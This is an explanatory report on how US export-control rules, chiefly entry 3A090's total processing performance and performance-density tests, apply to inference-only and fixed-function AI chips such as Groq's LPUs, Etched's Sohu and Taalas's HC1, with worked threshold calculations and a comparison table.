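# Inference-only and fixed-function AI chips under compute-based coverage rules

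## What are inference-only and fixed-function AI chips?

Inference-only AI chips are processors designed or sold to run trained AI models rather than train them. Fixed-function AI chips are even more specialized, with circuits that support only one kind of model, or one particular model, and cannot be reprogrammed for another. Both differ from the graphics processing unit (GPU), the general-purpose chip on which most AI work runs. They pose a problem for governments because the main legal definition of an advanced AI chip, in US export law, depends mostly on how much arithmetic a chip can perform, and a chip for running models can have other strengths.

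### Training, inference and what a chip supplies

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and instructions for combining them with an input. Training sets the weights. The computer runs an example through the model, measures the error in the output, works backwards through the model to find how much each weight contributed to it, and adjusts the weights slightly. It repeats this over an enormous amount of data. Inference uses the finished weights without changing them, as when a chatbot answers a question.

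A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Inference has two phases. In prefill, the chip can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel because they are available at once. In decode, the chip generates the answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to run the whole model again for every token.

Llama 3 70B, the Meta model that the California chip start-up Etched used in its 2024 announcement *Etched is Making the Biggest Bet in AI*, illustrates the difference between prefill and decode. Its 70 billion weights fill 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, and each token takes roughly two operations per weight. Prefill of a 2,048-token prompt therefore takes about 287 trillion operations in one pass through the weights, or about 2,000 operations for every byte the chip reads. Decode for a single user reads the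 same 140 gigabytes for each token but takes only 0.14 trillion operations, or one per byte. Operators narrow the gap by batching, which means serving many users with each pass through the weights. Etched argued that batching makes a workload of long prompts and short answers depend mainly on arithmetic. The argument is reasonable for that mix but weakens as answers get longer.

An AI chip provides three resources: arithmetic, memory, and links to other chips. The arithmetic circuits multiply and add, which matters because most of the computation in a model is matrix multiplication. Memory has both a capacity (how much data fits) and a bandwidth (how fast the chip can move data in and out). The main memory is DRAM, which sits outside the processor die. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked DRAM with a very wide connection to the processor. SRAM is much faster and sits on the die itself,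 but there is little of it. Links to other chips become important when a model is too large for one chip or when thousands of chips train a model together.

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that 16-bit arithmetic performance doubled about every 1.4 years, while the size and bandwidth of off-chip memory took 3.3 to 3.4 years to double. Data movement has therefore become scarce relative to arithmetic, and much of the variety among inference chips comes from different ways of handling that imbalance.

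### From the general GPU to a chip for one model

The general GPU, such as Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra B300 from 2025, is at the flexible end of the range. Engineers first built GPUs to draw graphics. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe how Nvidia added features for AI, including 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and, from 2017, Tensor Cores, hardware units that multiply small matrices. The general GPU is now a programmable chip with HBM and fast links, and its owner can use it for training one month and inference the next.

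Nvidia's H20 is a GPU rebalanced towards inference, with low arithmetic performance for its generation but fast data movement. Nvidia designed it for the Chinese market to stay under US limits on arithmetic performance. In April 2025, the US government told the company that it still needed a licence to export it. The H20 is a programmable GPU, and buyers can also train models on it.

Groq's LPU, or language processing unit, is an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), a chip designed for a narrow class of tasks. It keeps weights in SRAM on the die, which makes decode very fast, and customers can load different models onto it. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) to Nvidia's chief executive, Nvidia agreed in December 2025 to pay $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and to hire many of Groq's key staff. On 16 March 2026 Nvidia announced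 its own inference processor, which incorporates Groq's technology. The office calls Groq's products "single-purpose chips", but the purpose is inference in general, not running one particular model.

In 2024, Etched announced Sohu as a chip that could run only transformers, the network design behind nearly all large language models. Supporting no other designs removed the need for much of the control circuitry, which left room for more arithmetic. The company said at the time that its chips would be useless if another architecture, such as the state-space model, displaced the transformer. Its current hardware is not limited to transformers. According to Converge Digest, a trade outlet that still uses the name Sohu, Etched's systems run Mamba, a state-space model, as well as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. Etched (2026) confirms in a press release that its clusters run "non-transformer designs"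 and reports that the first rack went to the trading firm Jane Street in July 2026. Either Etched changed the design or the 2024 announcement overstated how fixed it was. For a coverage rule, Sohu is best treated as a design that someone could build, not as the hardware Etched now ships.

Taalas, a Toronto company, has gone furthest by building the weights of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, into the circuits of its HC1 chip. In the company's launch post, *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic explains that this merges storage with computation and eliminates HBM. The chip doesn't have to fetch the main weights from a separate memory. Running a different model requires a new chip, which Bajic said would take two months from receiving the model. He offered the HC1 as a chatbot demonstration and a beta service for developers.

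Taalas also now belongs to a GPU maker, AMD, which completed the purchase on 17 November 2026 for about $2.9 billion, up to $1.4 billion of it conditional (박, 2026, *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*). AMD (2026) plans systems that combine Taalas's technology with its Instinct GPUs, though LeMagIT's *Puces IA* (2026) noted that how they would be combined was still unknown. If the plans hold, specialised chips will often sit beside general ones in the same machine, and a rule applied to each chip separately will miss part of what the machine can do.

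### Four meanings of "inference-only"

If a regulator exempted "inference-only chips" from a control, which products qualified would depend on how it defined the phrase. People use it in at least four ways, which cover very different chips.

"Inference-only" often means only that a company markets the chip for inference. *Nvidia rival Etched raises $800M with backing from Jane Street* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Etched's products as chips for running models rather than training them. OpenAI (2026) presents Jalapeño, a chip it developed with Broadcom, as an accelerator for language-model inference. Such statements establish that the chips are not intended for training, but not that training on them is impossible or even difficult. A regulator who relied on intended use would need a way to check actual use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that classifiers can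 identify AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power draw and network traffic, but that figure comes from cooperative cloud settings. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against an operator who disguises the workload.

"Inference-only" can also mean that a chip is poorly balanced for training, as the H20 is. Training on the H20 is possible, but it takes more chips or more time than on a GPU with the same memory and faster arithmetic. Whether that makes training impractical depends on the buyer's alternatives, and a buyer who cannot get anything better may train on it anyway. A rule based on balance therefore needs a numerical threshold, such as a ceiling on arithmetic speed or a ratio of arithmetic speed to bandwidth, and whoever writes the rule has to justify that threshold.

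A stricter usage covers only chips that lack functions needed for training. To train a model, a system must run the backward pass that assigns the error to individual weights, hold intermediate results until that pass is complete, represent numbers precisely enough to register small adjustments, and write the new weights back to memory. A chip designer can leave out some of these functions. Etched said in 2024 that its Sohu chip supported only transformer inference, which would mean the chip could not train models as sold. But the backward pass is mostly matrix multiplication, so a chip that seems to lack a function may only lack the software for it, which can be added later. Etched's 2026 product differs from what it announced in 2024, which is a good reason not to write a company's account of its own chip's limits into law.

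Finally, a chip may be physically unable to change its weights, which is true, or nearly true, of the HC1. No software update can retrain Llama 3.1 8B on that chip or replace it with another model; heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* states that the HC1 can execute nothing else. However, the chip supports low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of extra weights that work alongside the fixed ones and change the model's behaviour. Bajic describes this as support for fine-tuning but does not specify whether the HC1 can train an adapter or only run one trained on another machine.

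The effect of the imagined exemption would therefore depend on which meaning it used. If marketing were the test, a seller could qualify by changing how it describes the chip. If balance were the test, the exemption could release the H20, for which the US government decided to require a licence. A test of missing functions would require inspectors to examine the hardware and software, and to do so again after each update. A test of fixed weights would be the easiest to verify but would release almost nothing now on sale. No wording covers all four meanings, and exporters will choose among them if a rule leaves the phrase undefined, so a rule that uses it has to choose one and say how to test for it.

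### Why coverage matters

A rule's coverage definition determines which chips the rule applies to. In US export law, the central definition is entry 3A090 on the control list of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and administers the controls. A companion entry, 4A090, covers computers that contain such chips. Both entries rely on performance thresholds, chiefly total processing performance, a measure of peak arithmetic. Exporters need a licence to send a chip that meets the description to the destinations the rules name. They can usually ship other chips without one, unless the buyer or the intended use triggers another control.

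The same definition can matter beyond exports. Ansari points out that export controls rely on several abilities they do not provide: checking how a buyer uses a chip after the sale, detecting diversion through third countries, and stopping a restricted buyer from pooling many weaker chips. Proposed governance features, which are functions in a chip or its firmware that report, verify or limit the chip's use, are meant to provide some of these abilities. Ansari lists 20 hardware-level mechanisms, from existing cloud billing records to on-chip meters that would count operations.

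A law requiring such features must specify which chips need them, and it could do so by reusing the definition in 3A090. The law would then have the same gaps as that entry. For example, if a law required every chip classified under 3A090 to report its location, a chip just below the arithmetic thresholds would need neither a licence under the entry nor the reporting function, however fast its memory. Location reporting is supposed to catch chips that licensing misses, but it would miss these chips too. The law could also cover too much. A chip with fixed weights that exceeded the thresholds might have to carry a meter for training runs, even though it could never perform them.

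Gaps in hardware also last longer. BIS can amend an entry and change the licence requirement for the next shipment, but it can't add circuits to a chip already in a data centre. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would need 18 months to four years of development, then another four years to spread widely enough to be useful. A drafting mistake made today could still affect chips in use in the 2030s.

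This leaves open whether inference chips belong inside the definition. Some compute rules are plainly about training. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. If training is the concern, a chip that truly cannot train models looks like a natural exemption. But people use models through inference, for good or ill, and the letter from the Office of Senator Warren cites a forecast that inference will make up more than half of AI workloads by 2030. The legal question of whether the present rules cover these chips turns on the wording of the entry and the specifications of each chip, while the policy question of whether they should be covered depends on the purpose of the controls.

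## How do the export rules measure a chip's processing performance?

Entry 3A090 covers a processor if its total processing performance (TPP) is high enough, or if it has a lower TPP but a high enough performance density. TPP measures peak arithmetic performance, and performance density is TPP divided by chip area. BIS introduced both measures in October 2023 to replace a year-old test.

The wording discussed here comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024), a set of corrections that reprinted the entry in April 2024. BIS has since amended the entry, including by adding paragraph c, on HBM, but TPP is still the unit. Even the November 2026 rule on data centres sets its threshold in aggregate TPP, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

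### Calculating TPP

The basic operation in AI arithmetic is the multiply-accumulate, in which a circuit multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The technical notes to the entry give this formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 follows the industry convention of counting the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS usually matches the figure on a manufacturer's data sheet. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter calculates each unit's TPP and adds them together.

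Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of about 15,800. With 16-bit numbers it performs half as many operations per second, but each counts twice as much, so the TPP is the same. Similarly, BIS explains that a chip reaches the entry's main threshold, 4,800, with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16.

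When a chip's TPP differs between precisions, BIS instructs that "the highest 'TPP' value should be evaluated against parameters in 3A090", so an exporter can't move the chip below a threshold by quoting a lower value from another precision.

Some chips can run sparse operations, which skip multiplications by zero when the zeros in a matrix follow a set pattern. Manufacturers often advertise the resulting higher speed, which for the H100 is double the figure used above. BIS instead scores a chip that offers both modes on its speed "for processing of dense matrices", with no zeros skipped.

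The rate is a theoretical maximum, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) assumes is the highest value the manufacturer claims. The chip's performance in use does not affect it. When a GPU decodes for a single user, most of its arithmetic circuits sit idle until the next weights arrive from memory, but all of them count towards TPP. Relying on claimed figures also makes the measure hard to verify. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS acknowledged that designers may misstate a chip's performance to the foundry that makes it, and that a foundry can struggle to work out the true figure from a design file. BIS responded with a presumption based on features a foundry can check more easily.

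Multiplying by bit length can give two chips the same TPP even when one runs inference faster. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,000, and so does one that performs 500 trillion 8-bit operations. But if a model still works well with 4-bit numbers, the 4-bit chip can process a long prompt about twice as fast, because arithmetic limits the speed of prefill. Training generally needs longer numbers, so counting operations on short numbers for less makes more sense in a measure of training capacity than in a measure of inference capacity. A designer has to shorten both inputs to lower the multiplier, because a circuit that multiplies a 4-bit weight by a 16-bit input counts as a 16-bit circuit.

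### Performance density and the thresholds

Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. That area includes the whole of every logic die made with "a process node that uses a non-planar transistor architecture". In non-planar designs, part of the transistor stands up from the surface of the silicon. Manufacturers adopted these designs for logic chips at around the 16- and 14-nanometre generations. A chip made entirely with older, planar transistors has no applicable die area, so calculating its density would mean dividing by zero. The technical notes contain no instruction for that case.

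The area includes SRAM on the processor die, because the whole die counts, but excludes stacks of HBM, which are memory rather than logic. A chip that devotes much of its die to SRAM, as Groq's LPU does, therefore tends to have a lower performance density than one that fills the same area with arithmetic circuits.

Paragraphs a and b of the entry combine the two measures as follows.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
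|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The H100's TPP is more than three times 4,800, which is enough to put it under paragraph a regardless of its density. Its die measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4, also more than three times the density threshold in 3A090.a.2.

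Under the April 2024 text, an exporter needed a licence to send a data-centre chip to China if the chip fell under paragraph a. If it fell under paragraph b, the exporter could instead use a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing, provided that they told BIS beforehand and BIS did not require a licence within 25 days.

A chip with a TPP below 1,600 is outside both paragraphs at any density. From 1,600 to just under 2,400, a chip is outside if its density is below 3.2, and from 2,400 to just under 4,800, it is outside only if its density is below 1.6. In terms of area, a chip with a TPP just under 2,400 is outside if its logic dies cover more than 750 square millimetres, while a chip at exactly 2,400 is outside only if they cover more than 1,500.

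Lithography machines can print a die of at most about 858 square millimetres in one exposure. A conventional data-centre chip with a single die can therefore stay outside the entry at a TPP just under 2,400, if the die is large, but not at 2,400 or above. This gives a manufacturer who wants to sell without a licence a clear design target, which limits the chip's arithmetic performance and requires a large die but does not limit the attached memory.

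### From the 2022 test to the 2023 test

The original entry, from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covered chips that met two conditions. The first was a score of 4,800 on an earlier version of TPP, which multiplied bit length by trillions of operations per second. The second was a total transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second, in both directions combined, "to or from integrated circuits other than volatile memories". DRAM and HBM are volatile memories, meaning that they lose their contents without power, so the second condition measured links between processors and excluded memory bandwidth.

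The arithmetic score was hard to calculate. Companies commenting on the rule complained that "operations" had no consistent meaning in the industry. The 2022 notes also set an operation's bit length by its longest input or output. Chips commonly multiply two 8-bit numbers and add the product to a 32-bit total, so exporters could dispute whether such an operation counted as 8 bits or 32, a fourfold difference in the score. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) fixed this by naming the multiply-accumulate as the operation and using only the multiplication's inputs to set the bit length. The revision also dropped a separate line for analogue computing units, and paragraphs a and b now refer only to "digital processing units".

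The transfer-rate condition caused a bigger problem. Because 3A090 covered only chips that met both conditions, a manufacturer could take a chip out of the entry by slowing its links, without reducing its processing speed. A chip as fast as the H100 but with links of 599 gigabytes per second was outside the entry. Nvidia sold two such chips in China, the A800 and H800, which were versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links. In the explanatory preamble to its 2023 rule, BIS said it had learned that some chips outside the entry offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those inside it.

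The preamble is inconsistent about whether the revised entry keeps the transfer-rate condition. Under Topic 21, replying to a company that had asked for a clearer explanation of how to calculate the rate, BIS wrote that it "retains this parameter in the revised ECCN 3A090" (an ECCN is the number of an entry on the control list). But Section C.1 sets out the new paragraphs a and b without the parameter. The regulatory text, which is what binds exporters, has no transfer-rate condition in either the amended entry or the April 2024 reprint.

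A transfer rate still appears in 3A991.p, a neighbouring entry for less advanced chips, with a threshold of 150 gigabytes per second. But that entry carries only anti-terrorism controls, which under the 2022 rule required licences for Iran, Syria and North Korea. The reply to Topic 21 is therefore wrong about 3A090. It may be left over from an earlier draft. BIS made this kind of mistake elsewhere, and its April 2024 corrections removed several references to a "Note 4" that it had deleted from the entry before publishing it.

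Removing the transfer-rate condition closed one loophole, but under a test of TPP alone, buyers could still have combined a larger number of smaller chips, each below 4,800. BIS added performance density to prevent this. The threshold of 5.92 is consistent with that aim, because it is the density of a chip with a TPP of exactly 4,800 and a die of about 811 square millimetres, almost the size of the H100's. In effect, 3A090.a.2 covers smaller chips whose performance density is at least that of a very large chip at the 4,800 threshold.

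Suppose a designer divided an H100 into four equal chips. Each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the 4,800 threshold. But dividing a chip does not change its density, which would still be 19.4, so 3A090.a.2 would cover all four. If the designer made ten chips instead, each would have a TPP of about 1,580, below the 1,600 minimum, and the entry would not cover them at any density, as long as they remained separate integrated circuits. The density test thus does not prevent splitting, but it makes splitting less attractive, because ten small chips need more boards and links than four, and more of the work goes into moving data between them.

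### A test aimed at training

BIS said the 2022 rule was meant to limit China's access to advanced computing for military decision-making, weapons design, intelligence collection and surveillance. Some of these uses depend on running AI systems as much as on training them. In 2023, BIS explained its new thresholds more narrowly. The heading of the preamble section that introduces them gives their aim as "to ensure ICs for AI training are controlled" (ICs are integrated circuits, or chips). BIS justified paragraph b similarly, saying it covers less powerful chips that "a sufficiently well-resourced actor" could use to train large AI systems.

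BIS also asked the public in 2023 how to refine the entry so that it covers only chips that raise concerns for "training large-scale AI systems" (section D, question 5). (The preamble refers to this elsewhere as question 6, but question 6 is about where companies have their headquarters.) BIS evidently suspected that its thresholds also covered chips that mattered little for training.

Question 2 is a request for proposals for chips that BIS could exempt because their hardware prevents large-scale training. In its example, a product could contain up to 256 AI chips with fast links among them, but could exchange data with the outside at no more than one gigabyte per second in at least one direction. Training a very large model across many such products would be impractical, but one of them could easily serve a language model, since each token of text takes up only a few bytes. The exemption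 would therefore have freed a good deal of inference capacity from the controls, which makes sense only if training was the main worry. BIS had not added the exemption to the entry by April 2024.

The concerns behind the controls have always extended beyond training, though. The 2023 preamble also mentions China's use of advanced chips in the "development and deployment" of AI models, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, refers to "training or running" them. An exporter who argued that inference chips fall outside the purpose of the controls would have some support in the 2023 preamble and much less in the 2026 one.

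Designing a chip only for inference does not change its classification, because entry 3A090 contains no condition about training. Under Note 1, the chips in 3A090 include GPUs, neural processors, "text processors", in-memory processors and ASICs. BIS used the same list in 2022. A listed chip must still reach the thresholds, but a narrow design does not exempt one that does. An inference-only ASIC with a TPP of 5,000 is in paragraph a, as a general GPU with the same TPP would be.

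The only condition about a chip's intended use is in Note 2, which excludes from the entry any chip that has a TPP below 4,800 and is not designed or marketed for data centres. BIS explained that it did not want the new thresholds to cover a growing number of other chips over time. The note helps makers of graphics cards for personal computers, for example. It does not exclude inference chips sold for data centres, because the exclusion depends on where a chip will be used, not on whether it will train models or run them.

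BIS does consider purpose in two related provisions. Under the April 2024 text, a notification for the licence exception had to include the chip's TPP and density, along with a document showing its "intended design goal" and how the company markets it. That information could influence whether BIS asked for a licence, but only for chips the entry already covered. The other provision is entry 4A090, for computers that contain covered chips. In 2023 BIS told a commenter that this entry applies only to general-purpose computers and gave DNA-sequencing appliances as an example of equipment that it classifies elsewhere. A maker of servers built to run a single model might try a similar argument, but it would not help with chips the maker shipped separately.

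### What the test leaves out

Neither TPP nor performance density includes memory bandwidth, memory capacity or the speed of links to other chips. The 2022 test covered links but not memory, and since 2023 paragraphs a and b have covered neither. Dropping the link condition was a reasonable response to chips like the H800, but it removed the only part of the test that dealt with how well many chips work together. This is important in large-scale training, and the rule that dropped the condition named training as its target.

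Memory does appear in the 2023 rule, in a list of "red flags" that BIS gave foundries. These are facts that should make a foundry check whether an order needs a licence, and one of them is a chip that has both HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. BIS thus recognised that fast memory is typical of an advanced AI chip, but used it to help foundries spot chips that might exceed the arithmetic thresholds. A chip with HBM and a TPP of 1,500 could match this red flag and still fall outside paragraphs a and b.

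Arithmetic performance is a fair first approximation of what a chip can contribute to training large models, and an exporter can calculate it from a data sheet. It is a much poorer guide to decode. Two data-centre chips could each have a TPP of 2,300 and a die of 800 square millimetres, while one reads its memory four times as fast as the other. Both would have a density of about 2.9, so both would be outside paragraphs a and b. If the same model fits on each, the chip with faster memory can produce an answer for a single user up to four times as quickly.

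## Which inference chips fall above the lines?

Most data-centre inference chips have a TPP well above 4,800, so entry 3A090 covers them whatever their performance density. The exceptions are chips with low arithmetic throughput and some cards that split their work across several small chips. Groq's LPU is a useful first case because Groq sold it for inference, not training.

### Groq's two LPUs

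In a product brief, Groq (2024) rates its first LPU at up to 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 188 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is therefore 750 × 8, or 6,000, at 8 bits and 188 × 16, or about 3,000, at 16 bits. The higher value is 25% above the main threshold. The *System Overview* from ALCF, an Argonne National Laboratory facility that runs Groq hardware, gives the same two rates. The laboratory may have copied them from Groq, but coverage depends on the manufacturer's claim.

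Density would matter if Groq slowed the chip down to escape the entry. Groq's engineers told a computer architecture conference in 2020 that the die measured 25 by 29 millimetres, or 725 square millimetres. Groq uses a 14-nanometre process with non-planar transistors, so the density is about 8.3.

The rates in the brief assume a clock speed of 900 megahertz, and peak arithmetic falls in proportion to the clock. At 720 megahertz the TPP would be 4,800. Slightly below that speed, the chip would no longer meet 3A090.a.1, but its density would be about 6.6, so 3A090.a.2 would still cover it, as BIS intended the density test to do. The chip would drop from paragraph a to paragraph b at about 644 megahertz and leave both only below about 348. To sell it without a licence, Groq would have to cut the chip's peak arithmetic by more than 60%, and BIS would have to accept that buyers could not restore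 the original speed.

The Groq 3 LPU, the inference processor that Nvidia announced in March 2026, is further above the line. Nvidia lists 9.6 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second for a tray of eight chips, or 1.2 quadrillion each, and StorageReview gives the same figure per chip. The TPP is therefore 9,600 (1,200 trillion operations per second × 8 bits). ServeTheHome reported from the 2026 Hot Chips conference that a rack of 256 chips performs 315 quadrillion operations per second, which is 1.23 quadrillion per chip and a TPP of about 9,800. The small difference is probably due to rounding.

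None of these figures is labeled as applying to dense matrices. If Nvidia doubled the rate by counting skipped multiplications, as it does in some GPU specifications, the dense rate would be 600 trillion and the TPP exactly 4,800, which still falls under paragraph a.

A system of LPUs can also reach a high combined TPP when an operator adds chips largely for their memory, because each chip adds to the total. According to Nvidia, the first LPU holds 230 megabytes of SRAM and the Groq 3 LPU holds 500. Keeping all 140 gigabytes of Llama 3 70B's weights in SRAM would take about 610 of the first chips or 280 of the second. Those 280 chips have a combined TPP of about 2.7 million. Two H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can hold the same weights with a combined TPP of about 32,000.

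This matters under the November 2026 rule on data centres, which applies above an aggregate TPP of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster. Above that threshold, exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Five racks of Groq 3 LPUs would exceed the threshold, as would about 760 H100s. The H100s would have roughly 60 terabytes of main memory, while the LPUs would have only 640 gigabytes of SRAM, plus any slower DRAM the operator attached. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, but not inference in general.

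### Other programmable inference chips

The table below applies the same calculation to ten chips, using their makers' published specifications. Microsoft, Google and Meta developed theirs mainly for their own data centres, while Cerebras, d-Matrix and Qualcomm sell hardware to others. Google's Ironwood and Cerebras's WSE-3 are not strictly inference-only, since both are also offered for training. "Missing" means there is no usable figure from the maker. Where a card has several packaged chips, the row describes one of them.

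| Chip | Precision and peak rate (trillions per second) | TPP | Logic area (mm²) | Density | Main fast memory and bandwidth (TB/s) | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 16-bit, 125,000; dense rate missing | up to 2,000,000 | 46,225 | up to 43 | SRAM, 21,000 | a |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 4-bit, over 10,000 | over 40,000 | missing | missing | HBM, 7 | a |
| Google Ironwood | 8-bit, 4,614 | 36,900 | missing | missing | HBM, 7.4 | a |
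| Groq 3 LPU | 8-bit, 1,200 | 9,600 | missing | missing | SRAM, 150 | a |
| d-Matrix Corsair, one of two packages | 8-bit, 1,200 | at least 9,600 | missing | missing | SRAM, 75 | a |
| Groq LPU, first generation | 8-bit, 750 | 6,000 | 725 | 8.3 | SRAM, 80 | a |
| Meta MTIA, 2024 | 8-bit, 354 | 2,830 | 421 | 6.7 | LPDDR, 0.2 | a, by density |
| Qualcomm Cloud AI 100 Ultra, one of four chips | 8-bit, 218 | 1,740 | missing | missing | LPDDR, 0.14 | depends on area |
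| Meta MTIA, 2023 | 8-bit, 102 | 820 | 373 | 2.2 | LPDDR, 0.18 | outside |
| Google Coral Edge TPU | 8-bit, 4 | 32 | missing | missing | SRAM; bandwidth missing | outside |

LPDDR is low-power DRAM used in phones. The last column is a calculation, not an official classification, and it covers only paragraphs a and b.

Missing data rarely changes the result. Six of the ten chips fall under paragraph a on TPP alone, so their area doesn't matter. The uncertainty about sparse operations doesn't matter for the WSE-3, a single processor the size of a dinner plate, because its TPP would still be 250,000, far above the threshold, if its dense rate were only an eighth of the advertised one.

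The Cloud AI 100 Ultra is the only chip whose class depends on a missing figure, its logic area. Its TPP of 1,740 is above the 1,600 minimum, so the class depends on its density. It would be in paragraph a with less than 294 square millimetres of logic, in paragraph b with up to about 544, and outside both with more than that. A foreign buyer couldn't tell which applies from the peak rate and the memory specification alone.

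A chip's memory bandwidth has little to do with its class. Meta's 2024 chip is in paragraph a even though its main memory moves only 0.2 terabytes per second, less than a thirtieth of Maia 200's bandwidth.

### What puts a chip below

Chips with low arithmetic performance are the most certain to fall outside the rules. Google's Coral Edge TPU, a chip for devices such as cameras, would need 50 times its performance to reach even the 1,600 minimum. Meta's 2023 chip ran recommendation models in data centres, but it was also below the minimum, so it would have been outside the rules at any die size.

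An older manufacturing process does not necessarily mean a lower TPP. Meta used a 7-nanometre process for that chip and Groq used a 14-nanometre one, yet the Groq chip's TPP is seven times as high. The difference comes from how much arithmetic hardware the designers put on the die and how fast they ran it. A chip made on a process old enough to use planar transistors would fall outside the density test, but it would have difficulty competing in a data centre.

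A small die lowers TPP but raises density if the designer fills it with arithmetic circuits. Meta's 2024 chip has a TPP of about 2,830, far below the main threshold, but its die measures only 421 square millimetres. With the same TPP and a die of just over 478 square millimetres, it would fall under the less strict paragraph b. Meta could in principle have enlarged the die by adding SRAM, which would probably have made the chip better at inference. The density test can thus put the weaker of two inference chips under the stricter paragraph.

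Spreading the work over several chips can keep them below the lines if they remain separate components. Qualcomm's card performs 870 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which would be a TPP of 6,960 in one chip. The card has four chips, so each has a TPP of 1,740 and the main threshold does not apply. D-Matrix's Corsair card has four small dies, called chiplets, in each package. The exporter classifies the packaged component, so the four count together. Even one chiplet alone would have an 8-bit TPP of about 2,400 and would fall in paragraph a if it measured less than about 405 square millimetres.

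The density threshold therefore covers small chips packed with arithmetic units, but not chips that use much of their area for other things. From 1,600 to 2,400 TPP, an inference chip with a lot of SRAM can fall outside the rule even if a denser chip with the same TPP is covered. Above 4,800 TPP, extra SRAM doesn't exempt a chip, so Groq's memory-heavy LPUs are covered.

### Makers' classifications

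Nvidia's annual report for the 2024 financial year included the L4, a small data-centre GPU it markets for inference and video, among the products that needed licences after the October 2023 rule. The L4 has a dense 8-bit rate of about 242 trillion operations per second and a die of 295 square millimetres. This gives it a TPP of about 1,940 and a density of 6.6, so it meets the density test in 3A090.a.2 even though its TPP is less than half of the main threshold.

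For other makers, the best official clue is the BIS (2025) list of 33 "approved" chip designers, whose statements about their chips BIS is willing to trust. It included Cerebras, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Qualcomm and Nvidia, but not Groq or d-Matrix. Approval does not classify a company's chips, and the list also included Boeing and the payments company Block, neither of which is known for AI accelerators. But BIS said that applicants should have plans to produce at least one chip classified under 3A090.a, so a later application from an inference start-up would suggest that it plans to make one.

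Classification has mattered in practice in the Gulf, where Groq set up a data centre in Dammam, Saudi Arabia, and where Cerebras's largest early customer, G42, is based. In October 2023, BIS extended the licence requirement to country groups including D:4, which contains Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Based on the figures in the table, chips from either company needed a licence to go there from that date, unless an exception applied, even if they were suited to inference.

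A chip's type of memory may affect how BIS reviews an export application. Under a January 2026 rule, BIS (2026) can review sales to China case by case, rather than presume refusal, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the exporter meets other conditions. Groq's SRAM does not count towards the bandwidth limit. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s China-Ready LPUs Could Launch as Early as May; H200 Production Restarts* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Nvidia was preparing LPUs for China.

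### The foundry presumption

The calculation so far has relied on what makers publish, but a foundry may have only what its customer tells it. In January 2025, BIS concluded that this arrangement was too easy to abuse. It had seen Chinese companies and others use intermediaries and shell companies to get around the controls. It had also found that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors, the level in its existing warning to foundries, could reach the thresholds in 3A090. A customer could also order modest dies from a foundry, then have another company package them into a component that exceeded the thresholds.

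BIS therefore reversed the burden of proof for "applicable advanced logic integrated circuits", which are logic chips made on a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, or with non-planar transistors. When a foundry or packaging company wants to export such a chip, BIS presumes that the chip falls under 3A090.a and was designed for data centres. The law firm ArentFox Schiff pointed out that the data-centre presumption blocks the entry's exclusion for chips designed for other markets. A foundry can't avoid the presumption by accepting a customer's word that a chip is for cameras.

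The January 2025 rule gave three ways to overcome the presumption:

- **Designer status.** The designer is on BIS's approved list or qualifies as "authorised", a temporary status with reporting duties.
- **The foundry's attestation.** The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries of Country Group D:5, which include China, and attests that the finished component is below a transistor limit.
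- **The packager's attestation.** A packaging company on a separate approved list, which had 24 names in January 2025, gives the same attestation.

The limit is 30 billion transistors, with or without HBM. For chips without HBM, such as those that use only SRAM or LPDDR, it rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. BIS's explanation gives no separate figure for 2028. The higher limit for chips without HBM is one of the few cases where the rules treat memory as a sign of what a chip is for.

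The foundry estimates the number of transistors by multiplying the area of the die by the number its process can fit in a square millimetre. The 30-billion limit allows 300 square millimetres of silicon on a process that fits 100 million, but only 200 on one that fits 150 million. BIS chose process and transistor count because a foundry knows its own process and can check the count with the packager.

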